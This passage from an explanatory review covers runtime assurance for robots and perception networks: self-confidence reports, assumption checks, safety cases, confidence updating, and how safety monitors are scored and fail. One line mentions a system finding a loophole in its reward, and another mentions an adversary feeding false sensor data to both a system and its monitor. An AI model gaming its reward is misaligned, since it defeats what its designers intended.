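Finally, ten demonstrations used a human supervisor and a limit of 100 seconds, which this time included computation. Someone put a box in the robot's way. The robot stopped, detected the box with its camera, added it to the model, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it round the box by remote control and handed back control. The robot reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and drove on to its goal. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, so Conlon's separate studies of human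 operators are better evidence of how other people would use the reports.

### Checking the designers' assumptions

The roboticist Xuan Cao and colleagues have developed assumption-alignment tracking, which starts from the designers' assumptions instead of the robot's predictions. Every planning method relies on assumptions. For the warehouse robot, they might be that the wheels grip the floor, the map is correct, and the position estimate is accurate to within 10 centimetres. Designers write a small program to check each assumption, and the robot runs these programs as it works. This resembles checking an operational design domain, but the assumptions can also cover conditions inside the machine, such as whether the planner finishes in time.

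Unlike the surprise index, a failed check identifies what went wrong. Knowing that the wheels are slipping is more useful to an engineer than knowing that the robot is not where it should be. The robot may also detect the slipping before it has fallen noticeably behind.

Israelsen and colleagues raise several objections to checking assumptions. A complex system relies on a huge number of them, and checking them all could take more computation than the planning itself. Designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. A broken assumption may also change the chance of success without determining the outcome. For example, the truck can get through despite a faulty sensor if the gang's motorcycles break down. And a system can do something its designers never wanted without breaking any listed assumption, for instance by finding a loophole in its reward. Conlon and colleagues add that monitoring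 deviations from design assumptions can reveal a problem without predicting its effect on the task.

The robot can partly close that last gap by recording which checks failed on past trips and how long the trips took, then using those records to estimate how much delay usually follows from slipping wheels. The estimate could still be wrong, so Cao and colleagues add a second level of assessment, which estimates whether the first is right. Suppose the robot predicts a trip of 52 seconds while its grip check is failing. It can be fairly sure of meeting a 60-second limit if similar predictions were within 3 seconds of the truth on past trips, but not if they were up to 40 seconds too low. The second level also needs relevant records, and it will have few or none for a combination of failures that the robot has never met.

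A list of assumptions works best for known weaknesses that a sensor can check directly. Surprise can reveal a problem that nobody listed, as long as the problem affects something the robot predicts and measures.

### When the model is wrong

The most serious objection to machine self-confidence is that the system runs its simulations in its own model. If the model is wrong, every simulated trip can succeed while the real one is bound to fail. In the trials where the model lacked the wall, no number of simulated trips could have shown before the robot set off that its route was blocked.

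Surprise detection partly answers this objection because it compares the model with independent measurements. The trials are convincing on that point, at least for robots that fail to move as predicted. But an error in the model can't be detected until it affects a measurement, and by then it may be too late to do much about it. If a wall at the far end of a corridor is missing from the model, it causes no surprise until the robot sees it or runs into it.

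Detecting an error also doesn't correct it. Suppose the warehouse robot has to travel 30 metres and its model assumes a speed of 0.6 metres per second, so it expects to take 50 seconds. The floor is slippery, and the robot moves at only 0.3 metres per second. After ten seconds it has covered 3 metres instead of 6, which triggers a reassessment. The new simulation starts from the correct position but still assumes the old speed, so it predicts another 45 seconds, or 55 in all. The robot reports that it will be on time. Its forecast won't pass 60 seconds until it has been driving for 20 seconds, although the trip will take 100.

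If the robot had used its recent speed instead, it would have predicted 100 seconds at the first reassessment. In the threshold trials, the robot could update its model because the researchers had given it a sensor that recognised both the difficult patch and the wall. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the robot detecting and understanding what it meets. A laser scanner may measure a cardboard box and a concrete block as the same size, but the robot might be able to drive over only one of them.

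Some errors do not make observations differ from predictions. If false satellite signals match the position predicted for a drone, the index stays high while the drone drifts off course. The trials could not reveal this weakness, because the robots got accurate positions from the simulator or from a camera system in the laboratory. Very vague predictions can also keep the index high. If a model predicts only that the robot will be somewhere in the building, almost any position will agree with it. And when the drone photographs a bridge after its convoy has taken another road, its observations may still match its predictions, because the error concerns the goal. Task interpretation is supposed to cover that case, but the framework still has no working measure of it.

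The pattern of surprises could provide further evidence. If a robot reassesses and its predictions then hold, it has probably accounted for whatever changed. If they fail again within seconds, as they would on the slippery floor, the model still lacks something important, and a supervisor should give the latest score little weight even if it is high. Conlon and colleagues' algorithm has no such rule. It runs another simulation with the same model and reports the new score the same way as the last.

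## How should evidence from operation change confidence in a system's safety?

Failures in operation should reduce confidence at once, while uneventful operation should raise it slowly and only for the conditions in which it took place. It is harder to decide how large each change should be. When a robot reassesses itself partway through a task, the result applies only to that task. The people responsible for a fleet must decide whether the argument on which they approved the system still holds after thousands of tasks.

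### Safety cases and their indicators

That argument is called a safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the definition to a British defence standard and notes that UL 4600 also requires the writer of a safety case to define what "safe" means.

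Engineers usually arrange a safety case as a tree. For a taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be that it leaves the runway at most once in a million taxi operations. The claims below it might be that the network estimates the aircraft's position accurately enough, that a monitor detects large errors, and that the brakes then stop the aircraft in time. Test results support the lowest claims. The tree also rests on assumptions, for example that the airport keeps the centreline well painted. If the paint wears away, the test results no longer support the claim above them, even though they are still correct.

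UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators to catch such changes. Each is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain the standard's two kinds of indicator in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A lagging indicator counts past events, such as runway departures. A leading indicator tracks something that tends to precede them, such as unexpected activations of the emergency brakes. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, because they would reveal a problem only after an accident. It also recommends checking leading indicators against lagging ones. If brake activations double and runway departures stay the same for years, activations may be a poor predictor.

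When an indicator crosses its threshold, the safety claim it monitors counts as false. But a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, because the indicator measures only part of what the claim covers. A large safety case also has too many claims for engineers to give each one an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One would record any accident that the lower-level indicators did not warn of, which would reveal a gap in the set, but only after the accident had happened.

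### Turning counts into confidence

A threshold gives a yes or a no, and most evidence from operation is weaker than that. Subjective logic, a method of reasoning with uncertain beliefs, turns counts of successes and failures into three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

Here *r* is the number of successes, *s* is the number of failures, and *W* sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. For a true-or-false claim, *W* is usually 2.

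| Successes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.882 | 0.098 | 0.020 |
| 2,334 | 106 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The second and third rows have the same success rate, but the third has far less uncertainty because it is based on ten times as much evidence. Anyone who needs a single probability can add half the uncertainty to the belief, which gives (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2) when *W* is 2. Nine successes and one failure give 83%.

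Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the amount of evidence, so two thousand images from one sunny afternoon reduce it as much as two thousand taken over a whole year.

### The construction-cone detector

The last row of the table comes from Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Their system helps a car recognise roadworks on a highway, partly by using a neural network to find traffic cones in camera images. In tests before use, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. Because these counts don't measure the quality of the test images, the researchers used their judgement to add some extra uncertainty.

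They then ran the detector in a driving simulator. For each frame, a monitor calculated the share of nearby cones that the detector had missed, and counted the frame as a violation if it had missed half or more. After every ten frames, the monitor used the formulas above to convert the counts of good frames and violations into a new opinion. For example, seven good frames and three violations give a belief of 0.583, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.167.

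The update first adds the new evidence to the old. It then applies a refuting challenger, an operation from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). This operation moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, and it moves more when the latest ten frames contain more violations. It moves nothing if they contain no violations.

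Simple Bayesian updating would stop after the first step. Starting from the original test counts, three violations in ten frames would then lower the estimated detection rate from 95.6% to 95.5%. The 2,440 earlier results swamp the new ones, even though three violations in ten frames might mean that something has just gone badly wrong. Now suppose the second step moves a share of belief equal to the disbelief in the new opinion, 25%. Belief in the claim drops to 72% immediately, and it takes about 11,500 frames in a row without a violation to bring it back to 95%. (It would recover sooner with the researchers' extra uncertainty, which gives the old evidence less weight.)

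Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this asymmetry because a violation may call for prompt action, while the absence of one is only weak evidence of safety. The simple Bayesian calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so it is slow to register a change. A more elaborate Bayesian model that allows the rate to change, for instance by discounting old results, would also react faster.

Because of the penalty, the resulting belief is no longer an estimate of how often the detector works. If exactly one frame in every ten is a violation, then under the same assumption about the second step, belief would fall to about 41% after 100 frames, even though the detector passed 90% of them. Engineers can use a number like this to decide when to inspect a detector, but they shouldn't use it to predict failures.

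In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones blocked the view. Belief in the claim fell with the indicator and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. A short night-time scene left considerable uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. The rule therefore behaved as intended, but the simulation did not test whether acting on the changed belief would have prevented accidents.

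The choice of indicator matters as much as the update rule. A detector that missed four in ten cones would be far worse than the tests suggested, but it would never cause a violation. A frame with no cones nearby also counts as a success, so driving along an empty road would raise confidence in cone detection.

### Should confidence be a number at all?

Some safety engineers would not calculate such figures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a stricter rule from a method called Assurance 2.0. Once someone raises a specific doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. A single serious violation by the cone detector could then suspend the whole safety case.

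Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a number does not show how it was derived. They would mark a claim true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires consistent evidence, an uncontroversial reading of it, a trusted source and a recognised method. Otherwise the claim is "uncertain", and so is everything that depends on it. Their example is software that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. It matched human experts on the same photographs, but the experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. Until someone settles that doubt, the claim that the software is as good as a physical inspection stays uncertain, however many photographs it gets right. Nobody had yet tried their approach on a real case.

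*Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. A precise figure can also easily mislead without bad intent. The cone detector's calculated uncertainty was 0.001, but the researchers had to raise it by judgement because the calculation ignored image quality.

These objections are convincing about the decision to approve a system, but less helpful during operation, when a large fleet may produce new doubts every week and engineers have to choose which to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* accepts that doubts raised after deployment need an order of priority. Even a rough number can help set that order, provided nobody treats it as proof that the remaining doubts are harmless.

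### A separate estimate for each situation

A detector's overall failure rate can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose a detector fails 1% of the time in clear weather and 15% of the time in rain, and the weather is clear 90% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.4%. An operator who relies on that figure in rain underestimates the risk by a factor of about six. In clear weather, the figure is more than twice the true rate, which could lead to needless caution. More data would make the overall estimate more precise but would not correct these errors.

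*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, night" and "clear, day", and keeps a separate opinion for each. When the current situation is uncertain, a result can be split between several. For example, if there is an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, one failure counts as 0.8 failures for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. The overall figure weights each opinion by how often its situation occurs.

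The researchers first checked the method on 5,000 simulated trials in eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen. The estimates approached the true rates and remained more uncertain for the rare situations, as they should. Then they tested a neural network on real dashboard-camera images, counting how many of the people in the images it detected.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
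|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure is a fair guide for clear days but a very bad one for fog at dawn or dusk. That last row includes only 22 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 44%, but even 44% is well below 65%. Herd and colleagues say this result would justify either more testing or a restriction on driving in such conditions. The restriction seems safer until the tests are done. The 22 people may come from only a few images, in which case the plausible range is wider.

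With still less data, the starting assumption largely determines the estimate. The test images included one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. A plain success rate would be 0%, whereas the method gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. Neither is a useful forecast, but the high uncertainty in the second shows that this case has hardly been tested.

Dividing the data by condition leaves fewer examples of each situation. Six conditions with three possible values each make 729 situations, so the whole set of images would provide an average of only 34 people per situation. When the researchers mislabeled results from clear days as foggy, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The method also gives old results full weight, so confidence in a detector can stay high after the detector has become worse. And it counts all misses equally, although missing a pedestrian directly ahead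 is far more dangerous than missing one in the distance.

### Dynamic assurance and practical drift

Knowing that one component has become less reliable is not enough to determine how much more likely an accident is. Denney and Pai try to solve this problem with dynamic assurance, which they define as continued, justified confidence that a system is operating at a level of risk consistent with what the authorities approved. They mainly want to detect practical drift, in which people gradually relax safety measures to get more out of a system. Because nothing bad happens at first, nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk.

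The method starts from a diagram of how an accident could happen. Causes such as hidden runway markings lead to a hazard, here an aircraft too far from the centreline, which can lead to a runway overrun. Each barrier between these events has an estimated probability of working. Engineers link every measurement to the event, barrier or claim it is relevant to, and call the set of links the safety measurement basis. New data about one barrier then changes the estimated probability of the accident.

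The worked example, which uses invented figures, concerns taxiing on a wet runway at dusk. One barrier disconnects the neural network when the aircraft strays too far, and it worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). Operators later allow a larger deviation before the barrier acts, to shorten the time each aircraft spends on the runway. In the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails four times by the original standard. Keeping that standard is essential because the drift would not have appeared in the data if engineers had redefined failure to match the relaxed practice.

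Bayesian updating combines the tests with the operations, which gives (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10), or 71%. The new data also raises the estimated frequency of hidden markings. Together, the two changes raise the probability of an overrun from 16 to 24 in a million operations. The new risk is 1.49 times the approved risk but is still in the official category "low". If operators also relax the emergency braking, the probability rises to 240 in a million, fifteen times the approved level. Even then, the chance of no overruns in the next 1,000 operations would be 79%, so a clean record would not reveal the change.

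This is a clear improvement on waiting for accidents, but the example has weaknesses. It combines tests of the original barrier with results from the relaxed one, which is in effect a different barrier. The ten recent operations alone give a success rate of 60%. The indicator that Denney and Pai derive for this barrier allows at most two failures in ten operations, but a barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would exceed that limit by chance in 47% of such samples. Observing for longer would reduce these false alarms but delay the true ones.

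### When nobody knows the right answer

All these calculations require a count of failures, and in operation failures often go unnoticed. The cone monitor could count missed cones because the simulator supplied the position of every cone. On a real road, a car that misses a cone has no record that the cone was there. If later review of the recordings found only half of the 106 misses, the detection rate would appear to be 97.8% instead of 95.7%.

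Engineers can have people label a sample of the recordings, or compare the component's output with that of a better sensor. They can also run the component in shadow mode, where it processes live data without controlling anything, and compare its output with what the driver does. These methods take time, and a reviewer or second sensor may miss the same things the component missed.

Another approach is to predict the error, as *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) does for a network that estimates the position of a simulated taxiing aircraft. It uses a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown value from known values at similar points and becomes less certain as the similarity decreases. Asaadi, Denney and Pai fitted the process to 600 images from clear and overcast noons, for which they knew the network's actual error. On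 other images from the same conditions, 91% of the actual errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, close to the 95% expected of a well-calibrated method.

The method's uncertainty was noticeably higher in fog and on clear evenings, conditions missing from its examples. This is a useful warning, but an uncertain prediction can't replace a measured error. The method also failed in places under familiar conditions. During roughly the first 350 images of one clear-noon run, its uncertainty was large and some errors still fell outside the predicted range, possibly because its 600 examples included too few similar images. It also relies on features that the network itself extracts from each image, so if the network confuses two scenes, the error estimate may confuse them too. Engineers can use such predictions to choose which recordings to review, but should not count them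 as successes in a safety case.

### Failures too rare to count

The worst failures should be so rare that even perfect records would contain almost none of them. To be 95% confident that runway departures happen less than once in a million taxi operations, an operator would need about three million operations without one. At 1,000 operations a day, that would take about eight years, and after any major software update in that time, the earlier operations might no longer count as evidence.

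Aviation sets even stricter targets. Rushby recounts in *Indefeasible Assurance* that regulators use a target rate of about one per billion flight hours for failures that should never occur in the lifetime of an aircraft type. Demonstrating that rate from flight records alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. The whole Airbus A320 family had flown 62 million hours when he wrote, about 2% of that. Confidence in conventional flight software comes mainly from extreme scrutiny of how engineers develop it. A neural network is difficult to scrutinise in the same way because nobody wrote its rules line by line.

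Subjective logic does not make up for the shortage of data. After 10,000 operations without a runway departure, the formula with *W* = 2 still gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a departure. This estimate is a hundred times the target and comes entirely from the starting assumption.

Barriers fail more often than aircraft leave runways, so measuring their failure rates takes fewer trials. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million operations, and a few thousand trials are enough to check each barrier's failure rate. But if a power fault disables all three once in 10,000 operations, they fail together about a hundred times more often, and those few thousand trials could easily miss this fault.

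Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt calculated probabilities of such rare events, and see the ratio of new risk to approved risk as a partial remedy. An error that changes both figures by the same factor, such as an overestimate of how often the brakes work, cancels out of the ratio. Engineers could then have good evidence that the risk has risen by half without knowing whether it started at 16 or 160 in a million.

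## How far can a run-time indicator itself be believed?

People can trust a run-time indicator only to the extent that tests have established how often it is wrong, and only in conditions like those of the tests. Its error rates are also easy to misread. If the system is seldom unfit, most alarms can be false even when the monitor is good. A monitor that did well in tests may also miss any failure whose cause affects the monitor too.

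### Measures of quality

Engineers judge an indicator by several measures, each of which can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | Meaning | Weakness when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | When the indicator gives an 80% chance of success, the system succeeds about 80% of the time | An indicator that always gives the long-run average is calibrated but can't tell good conditions from bad |
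| Detection rate | Share of unfit periods in which the monitor warns | A monitor that always warns scores 100% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of fit periods in which the monitor warns | A monitor that never warns scores 0% |
| Warning time | Time between the warning and the failure | An average usually leaves out failures that had no warning |
| Useful operation lost | Share of the system's useful work lost to needless stops | It depends on how the system responds to a warning as well as on the monitor |

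Checking calibration takes a lot of data. Suppose a delivery robot reports an 80% chance of success before each of 20 trips and succeeds on only 14. Its estimates may still be sound, because a robot with a true 80% chance would succeed on 14 or fewer trips in about one in five batches of 20.

How early a warning must come depends on how long the response takes. Three seconds is plenty for an automatic brake, but for a crew who need ten, a three-second warning is no better than a missed failure. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) treats a robot's self-assessment as only one stage to measure, because the robot must also communicate it and a person must understand it.

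### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system is unfit for its task in 1% of minutes. Its monitor warns in 95% of those minutes and in 5% of the rest. Over 10,000 minutes, about a week, the results would be:

| | Monitor warns | Monitor is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System unfit | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| System fit | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The monitor gives a warning during 590 minutes, but the system is unfit in only 95 of them, so about 16% of the alarms are true. False alarms outnumber true ones because the system is fit for 99 minutes for every minute it is unfit.

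An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. This one raises the chance that the system is unfit from 1% to 16%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.05%. In the jammed drone example, a failure did 20 times as much harm as a needless takeover, so the operator had reason to take over once the risk of failure reached about 5%. If an unfit system always failed, the same operator should take over at every such alarm, even though five in six are false.

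Reducing false alarms would do more to make the alarms believable than improving detection would. If detection were perfect but the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, 17% of the alarms would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, without improving detection, would bring that share to 49%.

This problem may not show up in test results. If the system is unfit for half of the test, 95% of the same monitor's alarms will be true. The monitor's detection and false-alarm rates may stay the same in real use, but the share of its alarms that are true will differ unless the system is unfit as often in use as it was in the test.

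### The effect of repeated checks

A monitor that checks often has more chances to be wrong. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Successive camera images resemble each other, so their checks aren't independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower than it would be with independent checks. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and all 100 checks always gave the same result, the overall chance would also be 1%. Engineers who don't know how closely the checks are related can divide the total risk they accept by the number of checks. For example, a 0.05% chance per check keeps the total at or below 5% over 100 checks, even if they are related. But engineers need to know the number of checks in advance, and a stricter threshold means more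 missed failures.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) measures how false alarms on single images affect a whole journey. It proposes three metrics: safety gain (the hazard that a monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (the useful operation lost). In one trial, a simulated car drove 53 times past a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars, while smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults disturbed the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if an image lost contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

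The monitor looked good when scored on individual images. It caught about three-quarters of the images on which the pedestrian detector was wrong, and needlessly rejected 6.5% of all images. But its effect on the car's driving was poor. Without the monitor, about 8 of the 53 runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because a stop ended the run, so one false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed. A real car would lose less driving time because it could usually continue after a false alarm, but unlike the simulated car, it could not stop instantly.

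False alarms can also reduce safety. The same paper describes a drone that has lost track of its position and must choose a landing site from a camera image. Its monitor examined each candidate site at higher resolution and caught about 80% of the unsafe ones, but it reduced the hazard at the site the drone finally chose by only a third. Rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone no option except to stop its motors and parachute down where it was.

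*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, also favours evaluating a monitor as part of the whole system, for instance by running the same scenarios with and without it.

### A limit on false alarms for a whole episode

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate below a chosen limit however often people look at the results and whenever they decide to stop. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, describe a monitor of this kind. (The first author is Zhipeng Cao, not the roboticist Xuan Cao, who worked on assumption-alignment tracking.)

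The monitor checks a barrier certificate, a function that gives each state of a system a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside a chosen safe region, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance that the system ever leaves the safe region is at most its starting score. A robot arm that starts at 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving. But this limit no longer holds if the score drifts upwards, which can happen when engineers fit the function to limited data, or when the arm has a worn joint or a new load.

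To detect such a drift, the monitor bets against the certificate:

1. It starts each episode with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each step, it chooses a stake on the danger score rising. The stake depends on recent changes in the score, and is zero if the score has mostly been falling.
3. After the step, it multiplies its money by 1 + (stake × change in score). With a stake of 5, a rise of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.10 and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.90.
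4. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For a limit of 5%, that is 20 units.

Random rises and falls tend to cancel, but a steady rise compounds. Thirty-two gains of 10% in a row turn 1 unit into 21.

If the certificate is valid, the score doesn't rise on average, so no betting strategy has an expected profit. But if the score reached 20 units in more than 5% of episodes, a gambler who started with 1 unit and always stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 unit on average, which is an expected profit. The chance of a false alarm during an episode is therefore at most 5%, however many times the monitor checks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

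Engineers can also vary the threshold during an episode. A threshold that starts high and falls to 20 keeps the 5% limit and avoids alarms from brief disturbances at the start. One that starts low produces earlier alarms but weakens the limit. Each limit covers only one episode, so over 100 independent episodes the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 99%. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the accepted risk among the episodes when the risk across all of them matters.

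### What the experiments found

The researchers first simulated two systems with valid certificates, running 1,000 episodes from each of 1,000 starting points. With a limit of 5% and a constant threshold, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting point was 0.9%.

An added disturbance made one of the certificates invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the episodes, although the system never left its safe region. These alarms were statistically correct because the certificate no longer held, but an operator who cared only about the safe region would have called them false.

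Another system had a learned certificate that was wrong from the start. The system left its safe region in 43% of episodes, and stopping it when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 23%. Evidence against the certificate took about 300 steps to build up. In 100-step episodes the monitor never raised an alarm, so the absence of an alarm was no evidence that the certificate was valid.

The most demanding trial used a simulated robot arm controlled by a large learned model that turns images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand, and ran each fault 30 times. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, it stopped the arm.

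| Threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% | – |
| Low at the start | 27% | 10.6% | 2.6 seconds |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% | 3.2 seconds |
| High at the start | 10% | 36.1% | 2.5 seconds |

The safest result came with the weakest limit on false alarms. The trial is much better evidence about detection than about false alarms. No setting produced an alarm in the 30 fault-free runs, but a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 9.5% would have a 5% chance of doing the same.

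The median warning time can be misleading because it includes only failures that an alarm preceded. Changing from the low threshold to the constant one can only delay an alarm, yet the median rose from 2.6 to 3.2 seconds. The less sensitive monitor missed some failures that had previously had short warnings, so the median no longer included them. In the fastest failures, the arm left the workspace in under two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

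Stopping the arm also interrupted harmless runs. With the weaker of two pushes, the arm never left the workspace, but the low-threshold monitor stopped it in 15 of 30 runs. The number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Many researchers score monitors by whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues consider this the wrong target because unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. To test how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which they could do because they knew which images came from the network's usual data.

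The experiments covered 54 combinations of three collections of small images, two networks, and nine sets of unfamiliar images for each collection. Some of the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no category for. Others were blurred, brightened or pixelated, or contained tiny changes designed to fool the network.

Even with unknown objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of the combinations. It did worse with the altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers. The errors it missed were on familiar images, which a perfect detector of unfamiliarity always accepts.

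A detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones can still miss many of a network's errors, depending on the mix of images. Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. With 1,000 images of each kind, the detector catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. With 1,000 familiar images and only 10 unfamiliar ones, it catches 10 of 60, or 17%. The detector could therefore miss most errors where unfamiliar images are rare, as they may be in normal service.

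Guérin and colleagues propose scoring a monitor by the wrong answers it catches and the right answers it rejects. This changed how six published monitors compared. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out when the researchers scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images.

Their argument about how to score monitors is convincing, but it is not a reason to stop checking for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers say that most existing methods can serve the new purpose unchanged, and they recommend including unfamiliar images when testing how well a monitor catches errors. That test needs the right answer for every image, which engineers won't have for conditions they have never recorded.

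More recent comparisons use the error-based approach. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost to benchmark a driving monitor. The 2026 landing study by Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022 argument, uses the same measures on runway images.

The study's results in artificial fog show why a monitor can't be judged by its detection rate alone. In the thickest fog, the network was still right on 71% of the images. The monitor for unfamiliar images caught 96% of the wrong answers but also rejected 94% of the right ones, so it rejected nearly every image. The monitor of network behaviour rejected only 13% of the right answers but caught only 27% of the wrong ones.

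Whether rejecting nearly every foggy image is a fault depends on the monitor's purpose. The researchers defined the landing task for clear weather, so a monitor that rejects fog keeps the system within its operational design domain. But such a monitor doesn't help someone who wants to know which of the system's answers in fog are right. The fog was also added by computer to synthetic images, and there is still little evidence from real changes in weather.

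### When the monitor and the system fail together

A monitor is most useful when its errors are independent of the system's. In the example of 10,000 minutes, the monitor missed 5 of the 100 unfit minutes. Suppose a crooked camera that also feeds the monitor causes 10 of the 100 unfit minutes, and the monitor misses all 10. If it still misses 5% of the other 90, it will miss an average of 14.5 in total, nearly three times as many as before. Tests without a crooked camera would still show a detection rate of 95%.

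The landing study found a failure of this kind when noise in the images disturbed both the network and the monitor of its behaviour. As the noise increased, the share of the network's errors that this monitor caught fell from 12% to 6%. With the strongest noise, it rejected 46% of the right answers, so the answers it rejected were more likely to be right than those it accepted. One possible reason is that the monitor examines the network's internal values only for runways that the network marks, so it has nothing to examine when noise keeps the network from marking any.

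Shared training data can cause similar problems. Engineers often use a network's training images to teach its monitor what is normal, including those the network misclassifies. One network in the tests by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing such images from a monitor's training data slightly raised the average share of errors it caught, from 75% to 77%, with almost no drop in the share of its alarms that were correct.

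A mistaken assumption is harder to find because the tests may share it. In the robot trial, the researchers treated the whole workspace as safe, both when they trained the danger score and when they counted failures. If a person reached into the workspace, the arm could hit them without the score rising, and the run would still count as safe.

The monitor in that trial also had better information than it would have on a real robot. It received 134 exact measurements from the simulator, including object positions, while the arm's controller relied on images. A monitor on a real robot might have to estimate some of those positions from the controller's own cameras, and a camera fault would then affect both the monitor and the controller.

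An adversary who deceives the sensors can cause a shared failure deliberately, by giving the system and its monitor the same false information.

### What can tests establish about unforeseen conditions?

Engineers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate in ordinary operation, where examples are plentiful, but they have no examples for measuring its detection rate in conditions that nobody foresaw. Anytime-valid monitoring does not solve this problem, because it limits false alarms but not missed failures.

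Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, face the same difficulty in certifying AI systems before deployment. In their scheme, a regulator fixes an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and testers sample inputs from that range to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound does not apply outside the range, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that its reliability depends on how the testers choose their samples. Test results for monitors have similar limits. In their paper on the braking car, Guerin and colleagues add that such results apply only to the model and conditions tested, so engineers who retrain a network also need to test its monitor again.

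Testers can imitate an unforeseen condition by leaving a known one out of a monitor's training, for example by training it without snow and then testing it in snow. Success with ten such conditions would be encouraging, but the testers had thought of all ten, so the success rate may not apply to conditions that nobody has thought of.

Tests can establish more about the effects of a failure than about its possible causes. The robot arm's monitor was trained without examples of the six faults, but it detected many of them because they raised the danger score. Its alarm depends only on the sequence of scores, so engineers could feed it artificial sequences and measure how fast, and for how long, the score must rise to trigger the alarm. The result would hold for any cause that produced the same sequence, even an unforeseen one. It would not help with a cause that leaves the score unchanged,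 such as a hand in the workspace, or with one that does harm before there is enough evidence to trigger the alarm.

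## What should happen when an indicator falls?

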